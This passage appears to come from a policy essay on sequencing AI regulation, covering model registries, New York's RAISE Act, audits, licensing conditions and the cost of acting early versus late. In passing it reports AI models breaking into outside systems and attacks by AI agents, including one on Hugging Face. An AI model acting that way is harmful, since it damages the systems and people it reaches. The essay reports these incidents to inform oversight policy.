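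More developers also make a registry harder to run. When Guha and colleagues wrote, the Hugging Face platform held more than 120,000 models. If only 1% had needed an entry, officials would have had 1,200 to read. Guha and colleagues warn that overloaded officials will miss errors and the few entries that matter most. A registry designed for ten companies would need a higher threshold, or a much shorter form for most models, to handle hundreds.

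A government also has to allow time to build a register. New York needed about a year to prepare a short form for perhaps ten companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The office that will run the state's register got its first full-time employee the following September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its online portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*).

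A model registry requires far more than some other tools and would probably take longer to set up. A government can safely introduce those tools first, but it should start building the registry while officials can still name every frontier developer from memory. That period may be short, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly.

### Is a registry the first step to heavy regulation?

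Some developers would oppose even a short form, because they expect a longer one next year and then a licence requirement. Once officials have a list of models, an office and a legal definition of who is covered, they can add new duties with little extra work.

McKernon and colleagues reply that they want the registry to help governments decide "if, when, and what regulation may be needed". Evidence might show that a proposed rule was unnecessary. It could also let officials deal with a problem early, by contacting one developer, before it grew into a scandal that led to a harsher law. They keep licensing out of the registry partly so that a legislature would have to debate it separately.

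But the same authors list measures that a registry could support later, including compulsory impact assessments and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Legislators often propose several tools at once instead. Guha and colleagues note that proposals tend to bundle registration with more punitive tools, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined it with licences, audits and a new oversight body.

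China's experience offers some support for the objection. China first required companies to file their recommendation algorithms after launch, and later required approval before launch for generative AI. However, the government wanted control over the content of these services from the beginning, so it might well have required approval even without the earlier filings.

New York provides a more recent example. When Governor Hochul announced the new office's first full-time hire, she said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. The office had not yet registered any companies. Her statement gives developers reason to see registration as a first step toward broader regulation.

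Blocking a registry would do little to protect a developer from government intervention. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, although it had neither a model registry nor a licensing law. Officials who lack the information a registry provides may clumsily use whatever other powers they have.

Legislators could reassure developers more effectively by putting limits in the statute. They could forbid officials to reject a complete entry, require a new law before officials can block a model, and make the registry expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. A later legislature could still change these limits, but it would have to do so openly.

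### What the United States did

American governments have not followed any of the proposed orders. The first tool was a short-lived federal reporting duty that resembled a registry. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). AEI describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the summer of 2026, the federal government improvised control over releases. Voluntary audits expanded that autumn, and the White House accord then set deadlines for companies to hire auditors. There is still no general model registry, though New York's register of companies is about to begin.

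This comes closest to what Guha and colleagues recommended, and it confirms that incident duties and audits can begin without a registry. Bot Mutiny notes that New York will require every frontier developer to report incidents but only the large ones to register. The state could therefore receive its first serious incident report from an unregistered company.

The American experience is a poor test of this order because the early tools were so weak. California's incident duty missed the most serious known attack by AI agents, and its law lets each company choose what to promise in its safety framework. A registry would have fixed neither problem. It might have helped more in June, by letting officials compare Anthropic's test results with its competitors' before deciding to restrict Anthropic's models.

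California's approach also looks like the first half of what Schuett and colleagues proposed. The state let companies decide how to manage their risks, but it did not set a general standard for their frameworks or put experts in place to judge them. Schuett and colleagues wanted governments to build that expertise urgently, because a broad principle has little effect unless someone can tell a company that it has fallen short.

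New York has started to fill this gap late. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the registration deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It would have made more sense to hire the unit's staff first, so that they could help decide which questions to put on the forms.

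### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

Fears about a new technology can turn out to be exaggerated. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010, after Craig Venter announced a life form designed on a computer, Congress held a hearing and commentators worried about amateurs making viruses at home. One article described a hypothetical virus aimed at the president's DNA. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics.

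That story supports collecting information before regulating, since it took a study of the amateurs to show that the fear was overblown. It is less helpful as a guide to AI in 2026, because several companies' models have already broken into outside systems, so we know such things can happen.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. The figures are invented. Suppose a licensing law written today would waste $500 million a year on pointless tests and delays, while another year of study would produce a good one. If legislators take five years to replace the bad law, haste costs $2.5 billion. Waiting costs

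*q* × *H*,

where *q* is the chance that a catastrophe the law would have prevented happens during the year, and *H* is the damage. If *q* is 1% and the damage $100 billion, waiting costs $1 billion and is the better choice. If the damage is $1 trillion, waiting costs $10 billion and haste is better. But if the bad law expires after one year, haste costs only $500 million, and is better in both cases.

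So the speed with which a government can correct itself matters a great deal. New York amended the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. Congress left the FDA's 60-day deadline for rejecting a drug in place for 24 years and extended it only after the thalidomide disaster. Anderljung and colleagues worried in 2023 that premature rules would become similarly difficult to change, and something similar has happened to the compute threshold. Three states copied the figure from President Biden's 2023 order, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to be below it.

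Companies also adapt to a fixed rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed a slower one that stayed under the limit. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators have to decide whether such a response defeats a rule or achieves its purpose. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a licence may have made a safer model or just a more efficient one.

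Audits can suffer from haste too. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. Pymetrics, another hiring company, framed the questions for its own audit. It also published an auditing tool and helped lobby for the New York City law that made such audits compulsory. This is why Guha and colleagues insist that auditors be supervised. Even in finance, where supervision is well established, the board that oversees American auditors expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

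Officials can correct mistakes in a registry relatively easily, for example by deleting a question that nobody uses. Licensing mistakes last longer, because companies that already hold licences have a reason to defend the system. This favours starting the more easily corrected tools early, even if officials get some details wrong, and giving any early licence a narrow purpose and an expiry date.

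### Evidence for the next step

A legislature could decide in advance what would justify moving from one tool to the next. Anderljung and colleagues give conditions for licensing, and their reasoning extends fairly easily to the other steps.

| Next step | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Expand a list of companies into a model registry | Officials can't tell which model an incident report concerns, or they discover a frontier developer missing from the list |
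| Make audits compulsory | An investigation finds an important filing to be false, or a major developer refuses a voluntary audit |
| Replace a principle with a detailed rule | Most developers already follow the practice, and independent testers using the same method get the same results |
| Require licences for one kind of danger | Tests show that models give substantial help with catastrophic attacks, and milder rules have failed to make developers control it |
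| Drop a requirement | Officials have not used the information for two years |

Some of this evidence already exists. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR used different names for what appears to be the same model, which strengthens the case for identifiers. The first condition for licences looks close to being met for hacking, since OpenAI rated its own GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. The second condition is harder to judge because governments have hardly tried the milder tools. Illinois's compulsory audits, for example, don't begin until 2028.

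Evidence from accidents comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe, so the conditions for licensing have to depend on what models can do. A bill introduced in the House in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, which would provide some of the information needed, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

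A developer has a reason not to look for bad test results if it knows they could lead to a licensing requirement. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register each test before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials. They would specify the data and the measure of success in advance so that they couldn't hide a disappointing result. Government testers would still have to cover dangers that no company had chosen to test for.

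The conditions should also allow restrictions to end. If tests of a model found no severe risk but left a lot of uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues would restrict who could receive its weights and monitor it for, say, twelve months. If no evidence of severe risk emerged in that time, the restrictions could end. But the developer of a frontier model may have replaced it within twelve months. The monitoring period would be more useful for open-weight models, which people keep using for years, but a regulator can't take those back if the monitoring finds a severe risk.

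Somebody also has to decide when there is enough evidence. A legislature might take years to agree, and letting an agency expand its own powers would confirm what opponents of registries fear. One compromise would let the agency impose the next step after publishing its evidence, but the rule would lapse after a year unless the legislature voted to keep it.
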